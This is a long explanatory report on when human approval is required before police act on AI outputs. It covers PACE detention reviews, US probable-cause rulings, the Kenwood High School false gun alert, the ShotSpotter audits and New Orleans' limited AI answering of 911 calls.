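# Human sign-off requirements for AI decisions in policing and custody

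## What a sign-off is, and which police decisions already need one

A human sign-off requirement is a rule that police and custody staff may not act on the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system until a named person has authorised the action. Police forces, custody staff and courts now use AI systems to spot weapons on camera, sort emergency calls, match faces, draft reports and score detainees. Any of these outputs can contribute to somebody losing their liberty, so it matters who approves the next step and what that person must check first.

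The United Kingdom answers these questions mostly with laws that predate the technology. Winch (2026) points out in *Who governs the algorithm?* that the country has no comprehensive AI statute and that the government has left each sector to develop its own governance. Winch, a former West Midlands Police superintendent, wrote this as policing began a three-year, £140 million investment in AI.

Policing required many sign-offs long before it used any software. In England and Wales, most of them come from the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE). They are easiest to see by following one suspect. Suppose that on a Monday evening someone rings the emergency number to report that a man has just robbed a shop worker at knifepoint.

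### From the call to the arrest

A call handler grades the call and a dispatcher sends a car. PACE has no rule about this step. In *Should police AI have discretion?*, Sampson, a former UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, treats allocating response units as a computer-aided decision that involves no discretionary use of power, unlike ordering someone off the street. He is right about the law, because nobody's rights change when a car sets off. The choice can still do harm, since a caller whose robbery drops to the bottom of the queue may wait a long time for help.

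Suppose a constable sees a man who fits a robbery suspect's description. Under section 1 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, the constable may detain and search him only with reasonable grounds for suspecting that the search will find stolen or prohibited articles, such as a knife carried for use in a robbery. The constable doesn't need a second officer's agreement, but must take reasonable steps before the search to tell the man the constable's name and police station, the object of the search and the grounds for it. The constable must normally make a written record afterwards, and the man can ask for a copy within three months.

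If the police want to stop every vehicle in an area to look for the robber, Parliament generally requires a superintendent or more senior officer, rather than a constable, to authorise the road check in writing. That officer needs reasonable grounds for believing that the offence is indictable (serious enough for a Crown Court trial) and for suspecting that the man is, or is about to be, in the area. Unlike an individual stop, which rests on the constable's suspicion of the person stopped, a road check mostly stops people whom nobody suspects of anything.

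The arrest is again the constable's own decision. According to the College of Policing's *Response, arrest and detention*, a lawful arrest requires a person's involvement, suspected involvement or attempted involvement in an offence, and reasonable grounds for believing that the arrest is necessary. Officers must release the suspect if new information indicates that he was not responsible, or if the grounds cease to exist for another reason. Suspicion must therefore last as long as the arrest, which matters a good deal when the original grounds were a computer's suggestion.

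To search the man's home for the stolen money, the police may need a warrant from a magistrate, though some searches after an arrest don't require one. A magistrate can issue a warrant under section 8 of PACE if there are reasonable grounds for believing that someone has committed an indictable offence and that the premises hold relevant evidence likely to be of substantial value to the investigation. A constable applies in writing and answers the magistrate's questions on oath, without the occupier there to contest the application.

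### The detention timetable

At the police station, different people make the decisions, and the rank required rises the longer the suspect is held. Section 37 of the Act gives the first decision to the custody officer, who is normally at least a sergeant and must not be involved in investigating the offence. (An officer of any rank may stand in if no custody officer is readily available.) The custody officer first decides whether there is enough evidence to charge the suspect. If there is not, the officer must release him unless he or she has reasonable grounds for believing that detention is necessary to secure or preserve evidence, or to obtain it by questioning the suspect. The custody officer then writes down the grounds for detention, normally in front of the suspect, and tells him what they are.

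Section 41 allows 24 hours' detention without charge. The clock starts at the "relevant time", which in an ordinary case is when the suspect arrives at the first police station. The table assumes that the man arrives at 21:00 on Monday, that the custody officer authorises detention at 21:20, and that every later decision comes as late as the Act ordinarily permits.

| Latest time | Who decides | What that person must find |
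|---|---|---|
| Monday 21:20 | Custody officer | Too little evidence to charge; detention necessary to secure, preserve or obtain evidence |
| Tuesday 03:20 (6 hours after the first authorisation) | Inspector from outside the investigation | The grounds still hold |
| Tuesday 12:20 (9 hours after the first review) | Inspector from outside the investigation | The grounds still hold |
| Tuesday 21:00 (24 hours after arrival) | Superintendent, for detention up to the 36th hour | Detention still necessary; indictable offence; diligent and expeditious investigation |
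| Wednesday 09:00 (36 hours) | Magistrates' court, for up to 36 hours more | The same conditions, at a hearing |
| Thursday 21:00 (72 hours) | Magistrates' court, by extending the warrant | The same conditions |
| Friday 21:00 (96 hours) | Nobody can extend | The police must charge or release |

The superintendent's power comes from section 42, *Authorisation of continued detention*. An authorisation has no effect if it is given after the 24th hour, and it cannot be given before the second review, so a superintendent cannot authorise continued detention at the outset. The superintendent must first give the suspect or an available solicitor a chance to make representations.

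The magistrates' hearing under section 43, *Warrants of further detention*, is the most demanding check of the series. A constable applies on oath. The suspect must have a copy of the written application, must be in court, and is entitled to a lawyer. The application must set out the nature of the offence, the general nature of the evidence behind the arrest, the inquiries made and still planned, and why the suspect must stay in detention for those inquiries. The court must dismiss the application if the police make it after the 36th hour when they could reasonably have applied earlier. Section 44, *Extension of warrants of further detention*, as it stood in August 2020, allows extensions of up to 36 hours each, with total detention limited to 96 hours.

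In *Gary Roberts v Mervyn Jones* (1999), the police argued that missing one of these steps did not matter if the suspect would have stayed in his cell anyway. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument. As summarised by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, the judges held that nobody could defend a detention by arguing that a review would have approved it, or that good grounds existed all along. The decision itself makes the detention lawful. This case would count against a force that let software run the reviews on the theory that inspectors nearly always agree.

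Inspectors may well agree to detention nearly every time. A report on police custody by Transform Justice (2023), a charity that campaigns on the justice system, lists "the automatic authorisation of detention" and ineffective reviews by inspectors among custody's longstanding problems. It also puts the average detention at about thirteen hours, up from about nine a decade before. That falls between the latest times for the first and second reviews, so a detainee held for the average time meets a custody officer and perhaps one inspector, and leaves before a superintendent or a court is involved. The fewest detainees therefore reach the superintendent and the court, which are the strongest safeguards in the table.

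Transform Justice also notes that custody officers find it hard to uphold the safeguards when senior officers try to influence detention decisions. PACE partly addresses this for reviews. If a more senior officer gives directions that conflict with the review officer's decision, the review officer must refer the matter at once to a superintendent responsible for the station. The rank requirements are also somewhat flexible. Under *PACE Code C 2023*, the code of practice on detention, a sergeant authorised to perform an inspector's functions may give an authority that the code reserves for an inspector, and a chief inspector authorised to perform a superintendent's functions may give one that it reserves for a superintendent.

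Once the police have released a suspect at the end of the permitted detention time, they need a warrant to arrest him again for the same offence, unless new evidence has emerged or they have analysed existing evidence in a way they could not reasonably have done before. Running a month-old recording through an AI face search counts as analysing existing evidence. A court would decide whether the police could reasonably have run the search earlier.

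### Charge, bail and remand

When the evidence is sufficient, the custody officer can charge the man, release him on bail without charge, release him without charge or bail, or keep him in custody or on bail while the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the Crown Prosecution Service, decides whether to charge him. The custody officer chooses among these four options, even though a prosecutor may then make the charging decision.

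After a charge, the custody officer also decides on police bail. If the man stays in custody, section 46 requires the police to bring him before a magistrates' court as soon as practicable and no later than its first sitting after the charge. From then on, a court decides whether he is detained. Under *Remands in custody for more than eight days*, a provision of magistrates' court law, magistrates may remand him in custody for more than eight clear days only if they have already remanded him once for the same offence, he is before them, and they have heard the parties and set a date for the next stage of the case.

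### The American rule

The United States has different rules for arrest, but their effect is similar. Police need probable cause to make an arrest, which is a higher standard than the reasonable suspicion that justifies a brief stop. The Supreme Court has defined probable cause as facts that would lead a prudent person to believe the suspect has committed or is committing a crime. The Court prefers that a judge apply this standard before an arrest, but does not require it.

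The US Supreme Court's *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) explains why. Two men arrested in Dade County, Florida, in March 1971 stayed in jail on charges that a prosecutor had filed without a judge reviewing the evidence. Florida law offered them a possible hearing only after 30 days, or at arraignment (the formal reading of charges), which often came a month or more after arrest. The Court held that a prosecutor's view of the evidence cannot justify extended detention and that a judicial officer has to find probable cause. The justices accepted that the police could not wait for a judge before every arrest. But once a suspect is in custody, he cannot escape or commit further crimes while a judge reads the papers, so the reason for acting without a judge no longer applies.

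An emergency can justify delaying review by an independent person until the emergency has passed, but not skipping it. This reasoning applies quite directly to AI decisions.

*Gerstein* required a "prompt" finding but did not set a time limit. Riverside County in California combined the finding with arraignment and did not count weekends or holidays, so someone arrested late in the week could wait five days, or seven over Thanksgiving. In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the US Supreme Court set the outer limit at 48 hours after a warrantless arrest. The detainee has to prove that a delay within that limit was unreasonable, but after 48 hours the government has to prove an emergency or other extraordinary circumstance, and a weekend does not qualify. Four justices dissented, including Justice Scalia, who thought 24 hours was ample and objected that the majority had let administrative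 convenience keep innocent people in jail.

*Gerstein* allows an American judge to make the probable cause finding informally, with no opposing argument and no appointed lawyer, whereas an English suspect facing a warrant of further detention attends the hearing. The American rule is stricter on one point, though. *McLaughlin* gives delay "for the purpose of gathering additional evidence to justify the arrest" as an example of unreasonable delay, even inside the 48 hours, so an American force cannot postpone the judge's finding while it looks for the probable cause it lacked. PACE allows detention to obtain evidence, provided that the arrest was lawful. An English force that lawfully arrests someone partly on an AI match can therefore use the detention to look for corroboration, meaning evidence that does not derive from the match.

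### Five kinds of sign-off

The suspect's week contains several quite different acts that people loosely call "approval". Five are worth keeping apart, because they catch different mistakes.

- Authorising a deployment in advance. The superintendent who approves a road check decides where and why it will happen, and never sees the individual drivers. This can prevent a badly conceived operation but not a mistaken stop within it.
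- Confirming a single output. Somebody looks at one alert, match or score and decides whether to act on it, much as a constable decides whether a description really fits the man on the pavement.
- Attesting to a document. A constable who applies for a warrant on oath vouches for what the application contains. With an AI-drafted report, the officer vouches for sentences that somebody else, or rather something else, composed.
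- Authorisation by an independent second person. Custody officers and magistrates have no part in the investigation and have to be persuaded.
- Review after the event. An inspector's review of detention and an American judge's finding after an arrest both come when the person has already lost some liberty. They can end a wrong but cannot prevent its beginning.

These often depend on one another. A magistrate who considers a search warrant is independent, but knows little beyond what the constable's application contains. If the constable leaves out that the main lead came from a face-matching program, the magistrate's independence does little to help. This is less of a problem at a hearing for a warrant of further detention, because the suspect has read the application and can contest it.

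Sampson asks whether a given police system is "a decision-making tool or a decision support tool". As the five kinds show, that label alone doesn't establish who makes the decision in practice. A tool that only advises can determine the outcome if the person confirming its output lacks the time or information to disagree with it. The United Kingdom's statutory test of "meaningful human involvement" responds to the same concern.

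### Tempo, legal status and error visibility

The feasible kind of sign-off depends first on how much time there is between the AI output and the action. An officer responding to a suspected gun may have seconds, while a magistrate considering a search warrant may have a day and could ask for more evidence.

A person's legal status is their position in law (free, stopped, arrested, detained, charged or remanded), and some decisions change it. A dispatcher who sends a car does not change the robbery suspect's status. The custody officer who authorises his detention changes it from arrested to detained, which starts the sequence of reviews. PACE ties its sign-offs closely to these changes, which is why it has so much on custody and nothing on dispatch.

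Error visibility is how likely someone is to notice a wrong decision, who that will be, and how soon. A man arrested for a robbery he did not commit knows immediately that the arrest is wrong and will say so, though the police may not believe him. If a system wrongly grades an emergency call as minor, the caller may assume that all the cars were busy, and the force may never learn of the mistake.

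That last pair of examples also shows the difference between wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act. The sign-offs in PACE guard almost entirely against wrongly acting. If nobody signs by the 24th hour, an uncharged suspect is released without needing a superintendent's approval, so a missing signature favours the detainee. In dispatch, a missing signature can mean that nobody comes. A rule that a human must approve every response would protect people from needless police visits but delay help for people who need it quickly. Sampson makes a similar point when he asks what those who would allow police AI no discretion would say if its decisions could prevent sexual exploitation that nothing else could. He offers no evidence that they could, but the question is fair because a sign-off does harm when the machine was right and the human was slow or overruled it.

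The opposite danger is that the human never overrules the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person may act on a wrong output because it came from the system, or may overlook something because the system raised no alert. This can happen to officers who aren't lazy. If a tool has been right fifty times in a row, checking it again feels like wasted effort, and an officer who disagrees with it may have to explain why, while one who agrees usually does not. Winch warns officers against a "computer says no" frame of mind and wants them trained to understand the outputs. That is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement, and the experiments on overrides (decisions that depart from a system's recommendation) come mostly from bail courts. But custody practice gives some reason to take the warning seriously. If sergeants authorise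 detention almost automatically when a colleague brings in a suspect, they would probably not become harder to persuade when the colleague also had a score from an AI tool.

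## Sending armed officers after an AI weapon alert at Kenwood High School

Several American companies sell software that searches security camera images for guns. It runs on a building's existing cameras and is meant to spot a gunman before he fires. Baltimore County Public Schools, in Maryland, introduced one such product, made by Omnilert, in 2023. According to The Baltimore Banner, the three-year contract costs $2.6 million and the software covers 9,500 cameras.

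When the software reports a gun, someone has to decide quickly whether to send the police. People may die if the gun is real and the decision comes too late, but a false alert may lead armed officers to confront a frightened teenager who has no idea why they are there. At Kenwood High School on 20 October 2025, the people responsible for this decision took about two minutes to conclude, correctly, that police should not be sent, but armed officers still came.

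### From the alert to the handcuffs

Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Other details come from a court complaint that four students filed on 17 November 2026, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* describes at length. No court has yet ruled on the students' allegations.

At about 18:30, Taki Allen, then 16, was outside the school with three friends after football practice, waiting for a ride home. He had a bag of Doritos that his coach had given him. According to the complaint, the software flagged an image of him shortly before 19:04, with a confidence rating of 90%. The students allege that Omnilert's monitoring team then looked at the image and approved it. At 19:04 the alert went to five people in the school system and ten in the county police.

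Between 19:05 and 19:06, three of them reviewed the alert and cancelled it: the school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a police sergeant who worked with the schools. According to the complaint, they recognised a bag of crisps. The system automatically sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert.

At 19:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The students allege that she sent him a screenshot of Allen holding the bag. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica, she also wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct.

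According to the complaint, police were dispatched at 19:21. The first officer arrived at 19:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The principal's doubt was lost before the message reached the officer.

At least six cars came, according to the complaint, and many of the officers had their guns drawn. The students allege that the officers ordered all four of them to kneel, handcuffed them, and searched them and their belongings. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* instead reports that police detained four teenagers but searched only one. The officers found no gun. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* quotes from the complaint an officer's parting words to the boys: "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

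### Where the complaint and the Inspector General differ

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints about the software and reported its findings in November 2025, a year before the students sued. The students rely on parts of the report, but their account differs from it in several places.

The accounts disagree first about what set off the alert. The students describe software that mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. The Inspector General concluded that the bag was not the trigger, and attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an "unidentified item" near his hip or pocket. Omnilert said that the lighting on the bag and other image problems made the bag look like a gun. The Inspector General's explanation is hardly more reassuring than the students', since nearly all teenagers hold a phone near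 a pocket and few hold a crisp packet up to a camera.

The more important disagreement is about whether the principal missed the cancellation or overrode it. As the Banner summarises the Inspector General's report, she opened a link in a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image, and somebody zooming in on a phone could easily miss a cancellation arriving by text. She told investigators that she noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and hearing from the police that they had cleared the grounds. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer says that she "overrides the cancellation", which suggests a deliberate choice.

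The evidence so far fits an oversight better. The principal wrote that the object might not be a weapon and tried to reach the safety staff, so she doesn't seem to have been knowingly defying them. The complaint also quotes laughing messages that she and the resource officer exchanged afterwards. These may affect what a jury thinks of her, but they are weak evidence of what she knew at 19:17. "Override" is also a confusing word here because it can imply that the principal overruled the machine, when in fact she acted on its alert after three people had rejected it.

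The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. This allegation goes beyond the Inspector General's reported findings, which concern the schools' procedures. If the allegation is true, the officers skipped the last check available before the boys were on their knees.

The Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required anyone to notify the police. The complaint, as UA.News reports it, describes this as a finding that more than 99% of alerts were false. But an alert can be correct without requiring a call to the police, such as when a camera detects the pistol on a school resource officer's belt. The true share of false alerts could therefore be somewhat below 99%, though it is probably still very high.

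### Training and the question of bias

School officials told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The Inspector General received no attendance logs and could not verify this. The Inspector General also found that the school system had provided no individual training. According to UA.News, the report states that the principal had received no training on Omnilert. The school system retrained its administrators and police partners that November.

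The Inspector General found no racial bias in the software, reasoning that it takes no account of race or gender and looks only at moving objects. Allen and his three friends are Black, and his grandfather rejects the finding. The Inspector General's reasoning does not rule out bias, because a detector that ignores race can still make more mistakes with dark-skinned hands in poor evening light, for example if its developers trained it on too few such images. Testing for bias requires comparing false alert rates between groups of students.

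The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the boys had been white. Investigators could not answer that by examining the software. People who sign off on AI alerts bring their own prejudices, so investigators would have to examine their decisions separately.

### Why the cancellation did not bind anyone

*Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports that Omnilert's product pages describe a process in which the software detects a gun, a human verifies it, and the system then notifies people and starts the emergency response. If the steps happen in that order, a false alert that fails verification never reaches anyone who could act on it.

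Baltimore County's arrangement was more complicated. If the complaint is right about Omnilert's reviewer, it went like this:

1. The software flags an image.
2. A reviewer at Omnilert approves it.
3. The alert goes to fifteen people.
4. The school system's safety staff validate or cancel it.
5. If they validate it, they notify the police.

This list includes two human checks, and the alert goes out between them. The principal received it at the third step. The school system says principals get alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes" and that only the safety staff decide. But she was looking at a picture of one of her students, apparently with a gun, which a person at Omnilert had already approved. An Omnilert spokesperson told CBS News, in *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, that the image "was verified and forwarded within seconds". The superintendent used the same word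 for the later check, telling reporters that humans "have to verify" a threat before the police respond. Because both checks were described as verification, a recipient could easily believe that the second, more important one had already happened.

The cancellation was also only a message, which closed the event in Omnilert's software. The principal could still phone a police officer she knew. The resource officer and the precinct then handled her report like any other report of an armed person, although ten people in their own department had received the original alert and one of them had helped to cancel it.

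The Inspector General recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The Inspector General also recommended that executive staff and police train together twice a year. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports a warning that the schools lose control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

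Of these recommendations, sending alerts to fewer people would probably help most. Training can teach a principal to look for a cancellation, but she may still miss it while looking at what appears to be a gun. If the alert had gone only to the people who could decide on it, she would have had nothing to forward. The school system could also make the link in the original message open a page marked "cancelled" as soon as the safety staff reject an alert. The principal opened her link more than ten minutes after they rejected this one.

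### What a reviewer can do when nearly every alert is false

The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false alerts a day. Spread over 9,500 cameras, that would be roughly one false alert per camera every 26 months. Even a detector that seldom errs will produce mostly false alerts, because students with guns are much rarer than students with phones.

An invented example shows how this limits a reviewer. Suppose the software produces 1,000 alerts, of which 10 show a real gun and 990 are false, and a reviewer correctly rejects 95% of the false ones. The reviewer then passes on about 50 false alerts and at most 10 real ones, or fewer if they reject a real one by mistake. So at least five out of every six alerts that the reviewer approves and sends to the police are false.

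| False alerts the reviewer rejects | False alerts passed on | Real alerts passed on | Share of passed alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99 | At most 10 | At least 91% |
| 95% | About 50 | At most 10 | At least 83% |
| 99% | About 10 | At most 10 | About half or more |

A second reviewer who also rejected 95% of false alerts would cut the 50 to two or three if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. They usually aren't, because both reviewers see the same image, and what looks like a gun to one may well look like a gun to the other. The second check did work at Kenwood, where the school system's staff rejected the alert that Omnilert's reviewer had approved.

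The Inspector General's figures suggest that the second check did most of the filtering. If Omnilert's staff approved every alert before the schools saw it, the thousands of alerts in that count had already passed one human review, yet fewer than 1% needed the police. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its system deliberately passes on "anything that could be a firearm", because the company considers a missed gun the worst mistake it could make. That is a reasonable policy for a first filter, but it means that a recipient should put very little weight on approval at that stage.

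Because nearly all the alerts are false, a reviewer is tempted to dismiss them, unlike someone whose tool is nearly always right and who is prone to trust it too much (automation bias). A reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would be correct more than 99% of the time and would miss every gun. The percentage of correct decisions is therefore almost useless for judging whether the sign-off works. A school system could test this by mixing in staged alerts that show real guns and counting how many its staff catch.

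ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, relies on a single outside check by military and police veterans, who review the software's images around the clock at the company's operations centre. In a press release, ZeroEyes (2026) says these reviewers alert the police and the school directly if they judge the threat valid, often within seconds. This avoids Baltimore County's confusion over who decides, since nobody at the school sees an alert before a reviewer has approved it. But a reviewer's mistake goes straight to the police. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that ZeroEyes sent a school into lockdown over a pupil's clarinet a few months after the Kenwood incident. The company advertises thousands of verified detections, but without a count of false alerts, readers can't tell how often its reviewers are wrong.

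Police in Baltimore County still respond to false alerts. In November 2025, an Omnilert alert brought them to Parkville High School, where they searched the premises and found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False alarm at Parkville High School questions AI security* (2025). Students had to move during the search and then returned to their activities.

### Microphones that listen for gunfire

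Many American police forces have used a similar arrangement for sound. The best-known system, ShotSpotter, places microphones around a neighbourhood and estimates where a bang came from by comparing when the sound reached each one. An employee of the company then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, usually within a minute.

Chicago's Office of Inspector General audited the city's use of the system in 2021. The auditors checked the 50,176 alerts that the company had confirmed as probable gunshots between January 2020 and May 2021 against the city's records of what police found on arrival. Officers had recorded evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. About 2% of the alerts were linked to a recorded stop of a person. The auditors also found that some officers had cited the general frequency of alerts in an area as a reason for stopping or patting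 down someone there.

ShotSpotter replied that the audit had not measured its accuracy, which it put at 97% based on customer feedback. It also argued that a lack of physical evidence doesn't mean that nobody fired a gun. The second argument is good, because shooters tend to leave the scene and sometimes take the cartridge cases with them. The 97% is less convincing because it depends on the police reporting mistakes. An officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell a false alert from a real shot that left no trace, and so has no mistake to report. The 9.1% is probably roughly a lower limit on the system's accuracy, and the 97% an upper limit.

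The mistake at Kenwood became clear within minutes because the camera had flagged a particular boy and officers could search him. A sound alert gives only a location, so its errors are much harder to detect, and the consequences may fall on whoever is nearby.

### The case for speed

The argument for quick alerts is that a gunman in a school can kill people faster than police can drive there, so any warning before the first shot is valuable. Announcing a sale to an Ohio school district, Omnilert (2026) says earlier detection gives staff and first responders more time to act. An official in a Kansas district that bought ZeroEyes said that knowing the gunman's exact location gives officers a head start. After the Kenwood incident, a Baltimore County councilman who had demanded a review said the schools and the police had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, though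 he gave no details.

The danger of school shootings is real. In January 2025 a gunman opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert, killing one student and then himself. The software raised no alert. Omnilert's chief executive said the system had not failed to recognise the gun, because the gunman's position kept it out of the cameras' view. A student grazed by a bullet has since sued the company, alleging that it advertised "unparalleled reliability" when it knew or should have known of such limits.

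Antioch shows why schools want a warning, but it isn't a reason to weaken the sign-off, since there was no alert for a reviewer to delay. A human check can only catch errors in the alerts a system raises. Failing to send help is a separate error that also arises when an AI system answers emergency calls, as in New Orleans. David Riedman, who maintains a database of school shootings, doubts that schools need earlier warnings. He told Ars Technica that he had never seen a school shooting "where there was a lack of notification", and suggested that the money could have paid for a counsellor.

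The sign-off did not take much time at Kenwood either. The safety staff reviewed the alert in two minutes at most. The principal contacted the resource officer eleven minutes later, and the first patrol car arrived six minutes after that. If the gun had been real, the review would have accounted for a small part of the nineteen minutes between the alert and the car's arrival.

When seconds matter, human review and the police response can run at the same time. A dispatcher could send a car as soon as an alert arrives, tell the officers that nobody has confirmed it, and recall them if the reviewer cancels it. The confirmation has to arrive before the officers do, because ordering four boys to their knees at gunpoint changes their legal status, while sending a car does not. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about arrests in *Gerstein v. Pugh*, where it said an emergency could delay independent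 review but not replace it. At Kenwood, the alert had been reviewed fifteen minutes before a dispatcher sent officers.

### Who may reverse a cancellation

The students' lawyer asks about the principal, "Did she have the authority to do that?" The school system's published procedure suggests that she did not, since only the safety staff validate or cancel alerts. But it didn't clearly cover what an administrator should do if she disagreed with them. The school system has since told administrators to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools if they have concerns.

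Omnilert says "a canceled alert must stay canceled". That rule would have worked at Kenwood, but it goes too far as a general rule because reviewers looking at a single image will sometimes cancel an alert about a real gun. A principal who sees a pistol through her office window shouldn't have to ask permission from three people who have seen only a photograph.

A principal who knows something the safety staff didn't when they rejected an alert should be able to call the police at once, but one who has only the picture they rejected should have to take it up with them. The English rule on re-arresting a suspect whose detention time has run out similarly depends on whether the police have anything new. At Kenwood the principal had the alert and its video, and no published account suggests that she had seen Allen herself.

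Such a rule depends on somebody being available to answer. The principal told investigators that she had tried to reach the safety staff, and a principal who believes that a student is armed won't wait long for a reply. The police therefore need a way to check the alert themselves. If the precinct's dispatcher had been able to look it up, he or she could have seen its status before any car left.

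Besides damages, the students are asking the court to bar the schools from using Omnilert until staff and police have proper training and there are procedures to prevent a response to a cancelled alert.

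## AI answering emergency calls in New Orleans

An AI system that answers emergency calls can mistakenly leave someone without help, whereas a false weapon alert can send armed officers to people who have done nothing. New Orleans has had such a call-answering system on 911, the American emergency number, since autumn 2023. Under a narrow rule, some callers now finish a call without speaking to staff.

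The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the city's 911 line, adopted the tool because of car crashes. Its director, Karl Fasold, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each crash brings in 20 or more calls. In GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI*, a co-founder of Carbyne, the company that makes the tool, gives the example of a person calling about a heart attack who waits at the back of the queue because call-takers can't tell what a call is about until they answer it. In the same article, Fasold estimates that the district is about 40% short of full staffing.

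### The rule

The AI agent may take a call only under conditions that appear in the Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026):

1. Someone has already reported a crash, and the district has notified responders.
2. Every human operator is busy.
3. A new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash.

The agent then asks whether the caller is calling about the accident at that location. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. If the caller says "yes", the agent tells them that 911 knows about the accident and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have more information. Otherwise they may hang up. The agent cannot end the call, send responders or decide how urgent a call is, according to Fox News.

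Published accounts disagree about the second condition, that all operators are busy. GovTech describes a system that takes every call from within 200 metres of a live crash, whether or not operators are free. IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* cites district figures that put the agent's share at 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a crash. If the agent answers only when all operators are busy, they are all busy for at least three quarters of those calls. That is possible, since the calls arrive in a burst at an understaffed centre. The district could settle this by publishing how many operators were free each time the agent answered.

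### The newspaper story and its correction

Colin Wood (2024), in *New Orleans 911 is triaging emergency calls with AI*, reported on the tool two years before it became a national story. In summer 2026 the Shreveport Times, a newspaper in northern Louisiana, ran an article headlined "New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human". Tyler (2026), in *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls*, did explain that callers with a different emergency would reach a person, but left out the 200-metre limit and the condition that operators be busy. The article is dated 28 July, although the district says it appeared late on 6 August. The New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar versions, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

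The district objected that it was not replacing anyone and that the reporter had never contacted it. It also complained that the article gave no sources, though Tyler had credited GovTech for one figure. The district was right on the main point, and the newspaper changed the headline and text on 10 August. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) gave the full conditions in the district's own words. The newspaper then apologised in an editor's note, reproduced in *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (Orleans Parish Communication District, 2026).

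Fasold says 911 callers reach a human 90% of the time. The dispute over the headline distracted from the other 10% and from what happens if the agent sets aside the wrong call.

### Who decides that a call is a duplicate

The rule combines location, call type and workload. A circle with a 200-metre radius covers about 12.5 hectares, or several city blocks, so a caller inside it has probably seen the same crash, but not certainly. Crashes are a sensible choice because they happen in public, in front of many witnesses, and help is already on its way. The system asks its question only when every operator is busy, so the caller would be waiting anyway, and someone who answers "no" loses little time if they keep their place in the queue.

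No employee confirms that a particular call is a duplicate. The district authorised the deployment in advance, and after that the caller is the only human check. But callers don't know which incidents have already been reported. A driver who passes a second crash 150 metres from the first, and is asked about "the accident" at a nearby junction, may well say "yes". Sending doubtful calls to a human doesn't prevent this mistake, because nothing about the call seems doubtful.

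The default addresses some of the fears about AI call-taking. In Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), Stephen Wood, a professor and former air ambulance paramedic, worries about domestic violence victims who pretend to order a pizza. In New Orleans those callers would reach a person, because ordering a pizza wouldn't count as a "yes".

Wood's other worry, that an AI system would miss clues that a call is about a new incident, is harder to dismiss. He recalls that when he was a paramedic, a team was treating a critically injured person when a call came in from nearby about a similar injury. Dispatchers assumed it was the same incident until somebody wondered why anyone would report it 20 minutes later, with helicopters already circling. The call was about a different crash. The district could catch such cases with a simple rule, such as no longer diverting calls ten minutes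 after the first report or once responders reach the scene. Its published conditions include no such time limit.

A more serious emergency can also look like a crash. On 1 January 2025 a man drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street, killing 14 people. Fasold told GovTech's reporter that the AI agent answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a human, and that the system listed the attack as a hit-and-run for about 20 seconds. The handover worked, and a human who had heard only that a truck had hit people might have chosen the same label. But under the published rule, the agent should never take the first call about any incident. Fasold doesn't explain the discrepancy in the published remarks. Perhaps another crash was open nearby, someone had already reported the attack by another route, or the rule was different then.

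### Why a missed call is hard to notice

If the police send a patrol to the wrong place, the officers find out when they arrive. But if a caller reporting a second crash says "yes" and hangs up, the caller thinks help is coming and the district thinks the call was a duplicate, so neither has a reason to check. Responders at the first crash may spot the second if it is within sight. Otherwise, the injured people wait until somebody else reports it, and the district records that later call as the first report.

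Emergency call centres normally ring back people who hang up before anyone answers. According to Fox News, New Orleans still does this for callers waiting for a human. But Fasold told Audacy that a caller who confirms the crash and hangs up is "not an abandoned call", so staff needn't ring back. This saves time, as he says, but it also removes the call-back for the group of callers in which a missed emergency would be hidden.

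The district reviewed every call the agent handled in its first three months and told Fox News that it found no false positives or false negatives. A reviewer can tell from a recording whether the agent misheard a "no", but not which crash a caller who answered only "yes" was looking at.

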